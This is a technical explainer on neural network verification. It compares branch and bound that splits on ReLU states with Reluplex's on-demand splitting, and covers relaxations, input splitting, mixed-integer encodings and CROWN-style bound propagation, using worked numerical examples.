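# Branch and bound for neural network verification: splitting on ReLU states, compared with splitting only on demand

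## What is being verified, and why do ReLU states make it hard?

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. The requirement might be that an image classifier keeps its answer when a few pixels change slightly, or that a collision-avoidance network never advises a pilot to hold course when another aircraft is dead ahead. Much of the research concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which behave in one of two ways depending on the sign of their input. Branch and bound, a search method from optimisation, fixes chosen ReLUs in one of their two states and bounds the network's output in each case. Reluplex, an algorithm from 2017, first tries to repair a candidate counterexample and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repair keeps failing.

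### The network and the query

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector x from the layer before it and computes z = Wx + b, where training has set the weights W and biases b. It then applies an activation function to each component of z. In a ReLU layer, the activation function is max(0, z), so a positive value passes through unchanged and a negative value becomes zero. The value z that enters the ReLU is called its pre-activation. The output layer usually has no ReLU.

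Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLUs and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, −x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

Since h₂ − h₃ always equals x₂, the output is the larger of x₁ and x₂. Bollig then puts different weights into the same layout. The new network returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Its function is no longer obvious, though it looks like a rough maximum. Even three million evaluations would not show how far it strays from the maximum at other inputs.

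A verification query consists of a network, an input region and a forbidden set of outputs. The property to verify is that no input in the region produces an output in that set. An input that does is a counterexample. The verdict is SAT (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does, so UNSAT means that the property holds and is usually the result the user hopes for.

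For the robustness of an image classifier, the region contains every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from a given image. The forbidden outputs are those in which some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked queries of this kind on a network with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. At one test point, the query was SAT for ε = 0.05 and UNSAT for ε = 0.025, so the largest ε at which the network is robust there lies between the two.

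### Reducing the property to one number

In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) reduce each property to the sign of a minimum. To check that the output vector y satisfies c·y > d, they append a linear layer with weights c and bias −d, which gives the network a single output s = c·y − d. The property holds exactly when the minimum of s over the input region is positive. If the minimum is zero or negative, an input that attains it is a counterexample.

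Robustness requires the right label's score to exceed every wrong label's score. Each difference is a margin, and all the margins must be positive, so s is the smallest of them. A few extra layers can compute the smallest value, because min(p, q) = −max(−p, −q) and max(p, q) = p + max(0, q − p), which is a linear term plus a ReLU. If at least one of several inequalities must hold, s is the largest value instead. Any "and/or" combination of linear inequalities therefore fits into one network with one output. As Bunel and colleagues note, the conversion makes the problem no easier to solve, but it lets one procedure handle every such property, and a positive minimum also gives the margin by which the property holds.

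In this example, both inputs to Bollig's maximum network range over [−1, 1], and the property to verify is y < 1.5, which gives s = 1.5 − y. The output never exceeds 1, so the minimum of s is 0.5 and the property is true. The rest of this section is about how a verifier could find that out without knowing in advance that the network computes a maximum.

### Active, inactive and unstable ReLUs

A ReLU is active if its pre-activation is at least zero, and its output then equals its pre-activation. It is inactive if its pre-activation is at most zero, and its output is then zero. Its state depends on the network's input, so both states may occur within a region of inputs.

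A verifier finds out which states are possible by computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each pre-activation. The cheapest way is interval arithmetic, which pushes the range of each input through the layers one at a time. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU is active throughout the region, and if u ≤ 0 it is inactive throughout. If l < 0 < u, the bounds allow both states and the ReLU is unstable. (It may still be stable in truth, since the bounds may be loose.)

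In the example, the three pre-activations range over [−2, 2], [−1, 1] and [−1, 1], so all three ReLUs are unstable. If the region is restricted to x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−1, −0.5], the first and third pre-activations stay positive and the second stays negative. The network then reduces to y = x₁ on that region, with no ReLU states left to search.

The same simplification happens when we fix the states by hand. Fixing a ReLU as active replaces h = max(0, z) with h = z and z ≥ 0, and fixing it as inactive replaces the equation with h = 0 and z ≤ 0. These constraints are all linear, so once every unstable ReLU has a fixed state, minimising s over a region with linear boundaries is a linear program. A linear program minimises a linear function under linear equations and inequalities, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time.

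The trouble is the number of linear programs. Each unstable ReLU has two states, so N of them give up to 2^N combinations. Three ReLUs give eight, of which these four matter:

| States imposed | Output in that case | Smallest s |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ | 0.5 |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ | 0.5 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≥ 0 | x₂ | 0.5 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≤ 0 | x₂ | 1.5 |

The other four combinations put the second and third ReLUs in the same state, which is possible only where x₂ = 0 because their pre-activations are opposite. All the minima are positive, so the property holds. As the example shows, 2^N is only an upper limit because ReLUs in a network depend on one another, and many combinations of states are impossible or nearly so. Still, with 300 unstable ReLUs the limit is about 2 × 10^90, and no verifier can list the cases one by one.

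### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

No method is likely to avoid exponential growth on every query. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding a verification query for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm.

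Their hardness proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three true-or-false terms, and the question is whether all the clauses can be true together. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's terms, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of n such expressions, one per clause, equals n exactly when every clause is true. So a verifier that could quickly decide whether the network's output can reach n would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

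Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired two gaps in the published proof. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs an extra component that forces them close to 0 or 1, but the component in the 2017 paper also allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The second gap was in the proof of membership in NP, where Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate without showing that it can always have a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used the ReLU states, with one bit for each ReLU, and solved the rest with a linear program. The theorem still holds, and the repaired proof, like the table above, locates the difficulty in the ReLU states. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem is solvable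 in polynomial time however many inputs there are. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and one output.

This is the worst case over all networks and regions, so it does not imply that a particular query takes anything like 2^N steps. Running time varies widely even for one network. At one test point in the ACAS Xu robustness experiments, Reluplex took 6 seconds to return UNSAT for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for a radius of 0.1, with the same 300 ReLUs. On the broader safety properties that Katz and colleagues tested, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property, which is far short of 300. Running time also depends on training. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that an exact verifier by Tjeng and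 co-workers was fast on networks trained using verification bounds and much slower on normally trained ones. NP-completeness also does not favour one search method over another, since branch and bound and Reluplex face the same worst case.

### Relaxation

Verifiers avoid most of the 2^N cases by reasoning about many of them at once. The tool for this is a relaxation: a looser, convex set of constraints that contains every true behaviour of the network and possibly some false ones. For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation z, output h and bounds l < 0 < u, the usual choice is the triangle relaxation, which replaces h = max(0, z) by three inequalities:

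- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last of these is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). On a plot of h against z, the true ReLU is a bent line with its corner at (0, 0), and the relaxation is the triangle between that bent line and the straight one. Salman and colleagues credit this relaxation to a 2017 paper by Ehlers and note that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU, taken alone, can be tighter.

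The same triangle can be derived from an exact encoding that Bunel and colleagues describe. The encoding gives each ReLU a variable δ, equal to 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, with the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ). If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, which in effect allows a ReLU to be partly active, then eliminating δ from the last two constraints leaves the triangle's sloping upper line.

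Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the entire query into one linear program, but loses precision. In the maximum network, the program allows x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, h₁ = 1.5, h₂ = 0.5 and h₃ = 0, because each h value lies inside its triangle. These values give y = 2 and s = −0.5, but the true minimum of s is 0.5.

The relaxed minimum can therefore be too low but never too high, because the relaxed program contains every true behaviour and can only add false ones. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the true minimum is also positive and the property is proved. If it is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, since the point that attains it may be one of the false behaviours. The verifier must then run the candidate input through the real network. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes this check as a general need whenever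 a verifier uses a simplified model. Here the real network maps (1, 0) to 1, which is allowed, so the counterexample is spurious. If the output had been 1.5 or more, that evaluation, rather than the relaxation, would have shown that the property was false.

A better relaxation could in principle close the gap by itself, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem. Relaxing each layer separately is computationally feasible, and Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to measure how tight the best relaxation of that kind is. They compared the radius within which it could prove robustness with the radius at which an attack, a direct search for adversarial inputs, succeeded. The attack's radius was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger. Some of that difference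 may be due to the attack, since a better one might succeed at a smaller radius. But where the experiments included an exact verifier, the best layer-by-layer relaxation was not much closer to the exact answer than an earlier relaxation that needed less computation.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier that relies on relaxation alone is incomplete, meaning that it proves some true properties and gives no answer on the rest. A complete verifier returns the right verdict, SAT or UNSAT, on every query if given enough time, but it may take too long to be practical. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex, which is complete, timed out on 4 of the 45 networks for one property and on the only network tested for another. Completeness and soundness (never proving a false statement) are guaranteed only for the algorithm in exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues implemented Reluplex with floating-point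 numbers for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

To be complete, a verifier that uses relaxations must make progress even when a relaxation is inconclusive and the candidate counterexample is spurious. Branch and bound and Reluplex both do this by splitting a problem into two subproblems, one for each state of a chosen ReLU. In this report, "incremental" mainly means on-demand splitting, in which the verifier splits a ReLU only after repeated repair has failed to settle it. Incremental verification can also mean reusing the results of one query to answer a related one, such as the same property on a slightly altered network.

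## How does branch and bound split a network on ReLU states?

Branch and bound is a method for finding the minimum of a function over a large set of candidates. It divides the set into parts, computes a lower bound on the function in each part, and discards the parts that cannot contain the minimum. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published it in 1960 for optimisation problems whose variables must be whole numbers. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018) and showed that two verifiers from the year before, Reluplex and Planet, fit the same scheme. Both verifiers already split ReLUs into their two states. The 2018 paper added a common description that separates a verifier into components, so that a researcher can replace one and keep the rest. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via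 Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers follow this scheme and combine case splitting with bound propagation, which passes bounds through the network layer by layer.

### The algorithm

The search works on the single output s introduced earlier and needs a lower and an upper bound on its minimum. A relaxation gives the lower bound. Any input in the region gives an upper bound, because the minimum cannot be higher than a value that the network actually produces. The steps are:

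1. Bound s for the whole query. If the lower bound is positive, return UNSAT. If some input that the verifier has tried gives s ≤ 0, return SAT with that input as the counterexample.
2. Otherwise, put the query on a list of open subproblems.
3. Take a subproblem off the list and choose a ReLU that is unstable in it. Make two children, one with the constraints z ≥ 0 and h = z, the other with z ≤ 0 and h = 0.
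4. Bound s for both children. If a real input gives s ≤ 0, return SAT.
5. Discard a child if its lower bound is positive or if no input satisfies its constraints. Put any other child on the list.
6. If the list is empty, return UNSAT. Otherwise go back to step 3.

Discarding children is safe because every pre-activation is either at least zero or at most zero. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that proving every child therefore proves the parent, and that the same reasoning applies up to the original query. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the query is satisfiable if and only if at least one subproblem is, so one satisfiable child is enough for a SAT verdict.

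The subproblems form a binary tree with the original query at the root. Each node below the root inherits its parent's fixed ReLU states and fixes one more, while the other unstable ReLUs stay relaxed, so one leaf can cover many combinations of states. For example, if 300 ReLUs are unstable at the root and the lower bound is positive after three splits, that one bound proves the property for up to 2^297 combinations.

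Bunel and colleagues give a slightly more general version of the algorithm that finds the minimum itself. It keeps the lowest upper bound found anywhere in the tree and discards every subproblem whose lower bound exceeds it. It stops when the lowest upper bound and the lowest remaining lower bound differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, so they start the upper bound at zero instead of infinity. The algorithm then discards any subproblem with a positive lower bound and stops when it finds an input that makes s negative.

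### A worked example

Take a network with one input x in [−1, 1], two ReLUs and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, x + 0.5)
- y = 2h₁ − h₂

The property to verify is y > −0.6. Here s = y + 0.6, so any lower bound on y above −0.6 proves the property. The true minimum of y is −0.5, at x = 0, so the property holds by a margin of 0.1.

At the root, the pre-activations range over [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 1.5], so both ReLUs are unstable. Interval arithmetic gives h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≤ 1.5, so y ≥ −1.5. This bound is much too low because it pairs the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single x produces both.

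The triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound because it keeps h₁ and h₂ dependent on x. Minimising y sets h₁ to its lower bound, max(0, x), and h₂ to its upper bound, 0.75(x + 1). The relaxed output is then 2·max(0, x) − 0.75(x + 1), and its minimum, at x = 0, is −0.75, which is still below −0.6. The verifier runs the real network at x = 0 and gets −0.5, an allowed output, so the candidate counterexample is spurious and the root is inconclusive.

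(Other properties would need no split at all. The bound of −0.75 already proves y > −0.8, and the real output of −0.5 already refutes y > −0.4.)

Suppose the verifier now splits h₂:

| Subproblem | Inputs covered | Lower bound on y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −0.75 | split h₂ |
| h₂ active | −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −0.5 | proved |
| h₂ inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ −0.5 | 0 | proved |

In the active case, h₂ equals x + 0.5, so the relaxed output is 2·max(0, x) − x − 0.5, which is at least −0.5. In the inactive case, h₂ is zero, so y = 2h₁ cannot be negative. Both bounds are above −0.6, so the proof ends with two leaves.

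The verifier never fixed h₁ in the active case, although h₁ is unstable there. Relaxing h₁ adds no error because h₁ has a positive weight in y, so minimising y pushes h₁ onto the lower edge of its triangle, which is the true ReLU. All the error at the root came from the upper edge of the triangle for h₂.

Splitting h₁ first does not improve on the root's bound if the verifier keeps the old bounds of [−0.5, 1.5] for h₂'s pre-activation, because the triangle for h₂ is then unchanged. If h₁ is active, then x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x, so the relaxed output is 2x − 0.75(x + 1), which has a minimum of −0.75 at x = 0. If h₁ is inactive, then x ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0, so the relaxed output is −0.75(x + 1), which has the same minimum. The verifier must then split h₂ in both children, which produces four leaves. The leaf with h₁ active and h₂ inactive is empty because x cannot be both at least 0 and at most −0.5.

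Recomputing the bounds in each child makes those extra splits unnecessary. When x is in [0, 1], the pre-activation of h₂ lies in [0.5, 1.5], so h₂ is always active and needs no split, and y = x − 0.5 is at least −0.5. When x is in [−1, 0], the pre-activation lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The top edge of the smaller triangle is 0.5(x + 1), and the lower bound on y is again −0.5. Both children are now proved. *Learning to Split* (2025) says that bounds are usually tightened during the search to find ReLUs that have become stable in a subproblem and so need no branching there.

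### Three choices the algorithm leaves open

The steps above leave open which subproblem to take next, how to split it, and how to compute the bounds. Bunel and colleagues call these three choices the search strategy, the branching rule and the bounding method.

Their own programs take the subproblem with the smallest lower bound first. Some other verifiers work through the list in order. If the property is true, the order does not change the number of subproblems as long as each one's splits and bounds do not depend on the others, because the verifier has to prove the property on all of them. If the property is false, a good order can help the verifier find a counterexample early.

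The branching rule must produce parts that together cover the parent, since an uncovered input might be a counterexample. Bunel and colleagues also ask that the parts not overlap. The two ReLU cases in step 3 both include the inputs at which the pre-activation is exactly zero, but checking those twice is harmless. Which ReLU to split matters more than this overlap, as the example showed, and verifiers use various scoring rules to choose one.

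The lower bound must not exceed the subproblem's true minimum, or the verifier could discard a subproblem that contains a counterexample. The upper bound can come from any input in the subproblem, because the verifier computes it by running the real network on that input. Bunel and colleagues tried random inputs and the input that minimizes the relaxed linear program, which takes no extra work to find. A tighter lower bound usually means fewer subproblems but more work on each one.

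### Why the search ends

Suppose that N ReLUs are unstable at the root. Each split fixes one more of them, so no path from the root contains more than N splits and the tree has at most 2^N leaves. After N splits on one path, no triangles are left, and the linear program describes the network exactly on that part of the input region. If its minimum is positive, the verifier discards the subproblem. If the minimum is zero or negative, the network produces that value, and the minimising input is a counterexample. Either result is conclusive, so the search must end with the right verdict. This holds whichever ReLU the verifier splits and in whatever order it takes the subproblems.

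The argument requires a bounding method that is exact once every ReLU has a fixed state. Linear programming in exact arithmetic meets this condition, but interval arithmetic does not. In the example, fixing both ReLUs as active restricts x to [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic then puts 2h₁ in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0.5, 1.5] and returns y ≥ −1.5, although the true minimum of y = x − 0.5 is −0.5. No ReLU is left to split, so a verifier that had only interval arithmetic could not tighten this bound.

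More refined bound propagation has a related weakness. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) points out that standard bound propagation cannot fully use the constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 that splits introduce. Its method adds those constraints through adjustable parameters and is much faster than linear programming. A verifier with weaker bounds can keep the guarantee by solving a linear program whenever every ReLU in a subproblem is fixed.

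### Splitting the input region instead

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the ReLU states, usually by halving the range of one input. *Closing the Loop* (2026) represents each subproblem as a part of the input region and a set of fixed ReLU states, so one algorithm can make both kinds of split. ReluVal, the verifier introduced in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), splits only the input. It computes an interval that contains every possible output. If the interval is too wide to decide the property, ReluVal tests sample points for a counterexample, then halves an input range and repeats these steps on both halves.

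In the example, input splitting can succeed even with plain interval arithmetic. The first cut produces [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. On [−1, 0], h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y ≥ −0.5 and that half is verified. On an interval from 0 to w, the bound is −0.5 − w, which exceeds −0.6 only when w is below 0.1. Repeated halving therefore continues to w = 1/16, and the complete proof has six pieces. With the triangle relaxation, the first cut alone is enough, because x = 0 happens to be the point where h₁ changes state.

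The error on [0, w] is exactly w, so halving the interval halves the error. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* proves a general version of this. If the verifier cuts every input range of width w into N equal parts, interval arithmetic overestimates the width of the output range by at most 2Lw/N, where the constant L limits how fast the computed bounds can change with the input. The verifier can therefore prove any property that holds with some margin by cutting the input ranges finely enough.

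Cutting each of d inputs into N parts makes N^d boxes, which is too many when d is large. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so ten parts each give a manageable 100,000 boxes. But an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and cutting each into just two parts gives about 10^236 boxes.

ReluVal halves the input range with the largest estimated influence on the output, which avoids many cuts on a network with five inputs compared with cutting every input equally. This helps much less with images because no single pixel has much influence. If a pre-activation depends equally on five inputs with equal ranges, halving one range narrows the pre-activation's interval by a tenth, compared with less than a thousandth if there are 784 inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting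 intractable for applications such as image classification and reports that ReLU splitting scales better.

The number of unstable ReLUs, rather than the number of inputs, limits the depth of a tree of ReLU splits. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) tested Neurify, a successor to ReluVal that splits ReLUs, on digit classifiers that all have 784 inputs. With an hour per query, Neurify settled all 500 queries on the smallest network, which has 48 ReLUs. It ran out of time on 35 of 500 queries for a network with 100 ReLUs, and on 137 of 500 for one with two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs each.

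Wang and colleagues also gave ReluVal the same relaxation as Neurify and compared the two on these networks, using 100 random images and ten minutes per query. The better relaxation let ReluVal settle 15% more cases on average, but ReluVal still usually timed out when the allowed change to each pixel was large. Neurify settled up to 65% more cases than ReluVal. This is good evidence against halving pixel ranges, but it does not isolate the effect of the split, because Neurify also solved linear programs after each ReLU split, while ReluVal used only propagated bounds.

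Input splitting has advantages on networks with few inputs. Bunel and colleagues point out that it never creates an empty subproblem, whereas a ReLU split can impose a state that no input in the region produces. Halving an input range also tightens the bounds from the first layer onwards. Fixing a ReLU deep in the network may not tighten the bounds on earlier layers unless the verifier works out what the new constraint implies for the input. In Bunel and colleagues' tests on ACAS Xu, a simple input splitter and a simple ReLU splitter performed about equally well when both recomputed all the bounds with linear programs.

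Their results on images are less one-sided than the counting argument suggests. They tested a small convolutional digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, at first only on queries that a mixed-integer solver could settle in 100 seconds. Their best input splitter solved some of these queries, though far fewer than the mixed-integer solver, but four verifiers that split on ReLUs, including Reluplex and Neurify, solved none in that time. One of the four had done well on ACAS Xu, where recomputing every bound with a linear program was fast enough. The ReLU splitter that succeeded, which Bunel and colleagues had designed for such networks, used bounds that were faster to compute and a better rule for choosing the ReLU. So ReLU splitting on images works only if each subproblem can be solved quickly and the splits are well chosen.

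Input splitting can work poorly even when a network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues built 81 test networks with 5 to 25 inputs, in which the neurons of each layer had highly correlated weights. All the properties were true, and the methods that split on inputs did worst. In such a layer, fixing one ReLU also tightens the bounds on many others in the layer, while halving an input range has no comparable effect. These networks are artificial, and it is unclear how often trained networks resemble them.

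The direction of the cut can matter even with two inputs. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives a network that computes max(x₁, x₂) as x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁), for inputs between 0 and 1. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1. The ReLU changes state along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, but halving an input range only makes cuts parallel to the axes, so some box always contains part of the diagonal. If the verifier keeps halving the range of x₁ towards 1 and does not split x₂, the upper bound after n cuts is 1 + 1/(2^n + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Splitting the ReLU gives an output of x₂ in one case and x₁ in the other, and both are at most 1.

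This example is harder for input splitting than most because the property holds with no margin. Finitely many halvings would be enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.01. The example still shows why Hjort and Rezine cut the input region along the boundaries of chosen ReLUs. In their ACAS Xu experiments, this needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, but they do not guarantee that their procedure always terminates.

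### The mixed-integer encoding

A general-purpose optimisation solver can carry out the same search on ReLU states. The exact encoding introduced earlier is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Here, the variable δ of each unstable ReLU must be 0 or 1. A stable ReLU is already linear, so it needs no such variable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used this encoding to build a complete verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

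Fixing δ at 0 or at 1 produces the two children of a ReLU split. Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound. They let each undecided δ range between 0 and 1, solve the resulting linear program, and branch on a variable whose value is fractional. In the example, the solution at the root has x = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.75, which requires δ₂ = 0.5 but allows δ₁ = 0. Only δ₂ is then fractional, and branching on it splits h₂ and gives the two-leaf proof in the table.

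The encoding also contains the bounds l and u as fixed numbers, usually computed before the search begins. If the solver branched on δ₁ without updating them, both children would stay at −0.75, as they did with the old bounds above. A verifier written for neural networks can use the network's layered structure to recompute l and u in every subproblem. Bunel and colleagues developed their own search partly to find out how much such a specialised solver would improve on a general one.

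Tight initial bounds can remove most of the search. Tjeng and colleagues first compute l and u by interval arithmetic, then use slower linear programs only for neurons whose state is still undecided. They tested the verifier on a digit classifier trained for robustness, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The solver explored an average of 1.91 nodes per image, with a median of zero. When they computed the bounds for all valid images, without using the limit on pixel changes, the average rose to about 650 nodes. The mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting about an hour spent computing those bounds once for all images. Using the limit but skipping interval arithmetic left the average at 1.91 nodes and roughly doubled the time from 3.5 seconds, because the verifier used linear programs from the start.

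## How does fixing a ReLU state tighten the bounds?

A split tightens the bounds in two ways. It makes the chosen ReLU exactly linear, so the relaxation no longer adds any error there. It also adds a constraint, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, which may narrow the ranges of other neurons. A narrower range shrinks a neuron's triangle relaxation, or removes it if the ReLU becomes stable.

The one-input network from the previous section shows the two effects separately. It computes y = 2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x + 0.5) and x is in [−1, 1]. The root's lower bound of −0.75 was too low to prove y > −0.6. Splitting h₂ proves the property purely by making h₂ linear, since the bounds in both children hold even if x still ranges over all of [−1, 1]. Splitting h₁ helps only by constraining x, and only if the verifier recomputes the range of h₂'s pre-activation.

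### The cost of recomputing the ranges

Linear programming gives the tightest ranges that the triangle relaxation allows. For each hidden neuron, the verifier minimises and then maximises the pre-activation, subject to the relaxed constraints and the splits made so far. This takes two linear programs per neuron, so a network with 300 ReLUs needs up to 600 in every subproblem, while bounding the output takes only one.

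In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) point out that computing these intermediate bounds can easily become the bottleneck. Verifiers typically use a faster method for them and a slower relaxation only for the output. Many recent verifiers use the faster method for the output too.

### Backward bound propagation

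The cheaper method is bound propagation. A well-known version is CROWN, published in 2018, which works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output s as a linear function of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output h with a linear function of its pre-activation z. For a stable ReLU this is exact. For an unstable one, use a line below the ReLU if h has a positive coefficient and a line above it if the coefficient is negative, so that the expression can only decrease.
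3. Replace each z with the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs that defines it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain, then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression smallest.

The line above an unstable ReLU is the sloping top edge of its triangle. If every input may differ from a central value x⁰ by at most ε, the minimum of a·x + c in the last step is a·x⁰ + c − ε Σᵢ|aᵢ|. The input that attains this minimum is a natural candidate counterexample to run through the real network.

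Backward propagation, unlike interval arithmetic, keeps a linear expression until the end, so terms in the same input can cancel. It needs the bounds l and u for every unstable ReLU, which the verifier can get by running the same procedure on each hidden neuron as if it were the output.

### Choosing the lower slope

The output h of an unstable ReLU with input z is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower bounds, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, but backward propagation can use only one lower bound for each ReLU, so it needs a value for α.

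In the child where h₂ is active, y = 2h₁ − x − 0.5. Replacing h₁ with αx gives

y ≥ (2α − 1)x − 0.5

Choosing either edge of the triangle (α = 0 or α = 1) gives a bound of −1.5, which is too loose to prove the property in this child. The worst input is x = 1 at α = 0 and x = −1 at α = 1. With a line between the edges, at α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel, which raises the bound to −0.5 and proves the property.

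The best slope depends on the subproblem. At the root, the expression is (2α − 0.75)x − 0.75, and the best slope is α = 0.375, which gives a bound of −0.75, the same as the triangle relaxation. Xu and co-workers therefore find the slopes by gradient ascent, in a method often called α-CROWN. The verifier computes the bound, works out how it changes with each α, moves each α slightly in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps.

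### Bringing the split constraint back

Backward propagation can easily treat a fixed ReLU as linear, but it has no step that uses the constraint z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. Suppose that h₁ is active and the verifier keeps the old range for h₂. Backward propagation then gives

y ≥ 2x − 0.75(x + 1) = 1.25x − 0.75

For x ≥ 0 this is at least −0.75. However, the last step minimises over the whole input region and returns −2, at x = −1. The child's bound is worse than the root's because h₁ = x is wrong for negative x, where the real ReLU outputs zero. The verifier could keep the root's bound of −0.75, which also holds for the child, but then the split would not tighten the bound.

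*Beta-CROWN* (Wang et al.) restores the constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split ReLU. It subtracts βz from the expression if the split imposes z ≥ 0, and adds βz if it imposes z ≤ 0. In the example, the expression becomes (1.25 − β)x − 0.75. Setting β = 1.25 cancels the x term and brings the bound back to −0.75, even though the last step still considers every x in [−1, 1].

Any non-negative β gives a valid lower bound. On inputs that satisfy z ≥ 0, the extra term −βz is zero or negative, so adding it cannot raise the expression. Minimising over the whole input region instead of just those inputs cannot raise the minimum either. The result therefore cannot exceed the true minimum in the subproblem. A poor β only makes the bound loose. For example, β = 1 gives −1 and β = 3 gives −2.5, and both are valid lower bounds.

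For a network with any number of layers and splits, the bound is

min over x in C, z in Z of s(x) ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x in C of [(a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c]

Here C is the input region, and Z is the set of pre-activations that satisfy the splits. The vector a and the number c are the coefficients and the constant from backward propagation, and P and q describe how the multipliers change them. In the example, a = 1.25, P = −1, q = 0 and c = −0.75. The inner minimum ranges over C alone, so the simple formula for a box still applies. Gradient ascent can perform the outer maximization and adjust the slopes α at the same time.

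Wang and colleagues prove that if the intermediate bounds stay fixed, the best α and β together give exactly the optimum of the linear program with triangles and split constraints. The multipliers β correspond to that program's dual variables, which measure how much each constraint affects the optimum. In their experiments they take 20 gradient steps, so the computed bound may fall a little short of the optimum.

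### Subproblems that contain no inputs

The multipliers also help the verifier detect impossible combinations of ReLU states. In the example, no x makes h₁ active and h₂ inactive. Without multipliers, backward propagation gives y ≥ 2x, so the lower bound on y is −2. No ReLU is left to split, so a verifier relying on this bound could never discard the subproblem.

With a multiplier for each split, the expression becomes

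(2 − β₁ + β₂)x + 0.5β₂

If β₁ = 2 + β₂, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.5β₂, which grows without limit as β₂ grows. If a lower bound is above a value that the minimum cannot exceed, the subproblem is empty. The verifier doesn't have to show this, because it drops a subproblem as soon as the bound is high enough to prove the property. Here β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0 already give a bound of 0.

When every ReLU has a fixed state, the slopes α disappear and only β remains. The bound is then a concave function of β, so gradient ascent with suitable step sizes approaches its maximum. This keeps β-CROWN complete without a linear-programming solver. Wang and colleagues note that in practice the search usually finishes or times out long before it reaches a subproblem with every ReLU fixed.

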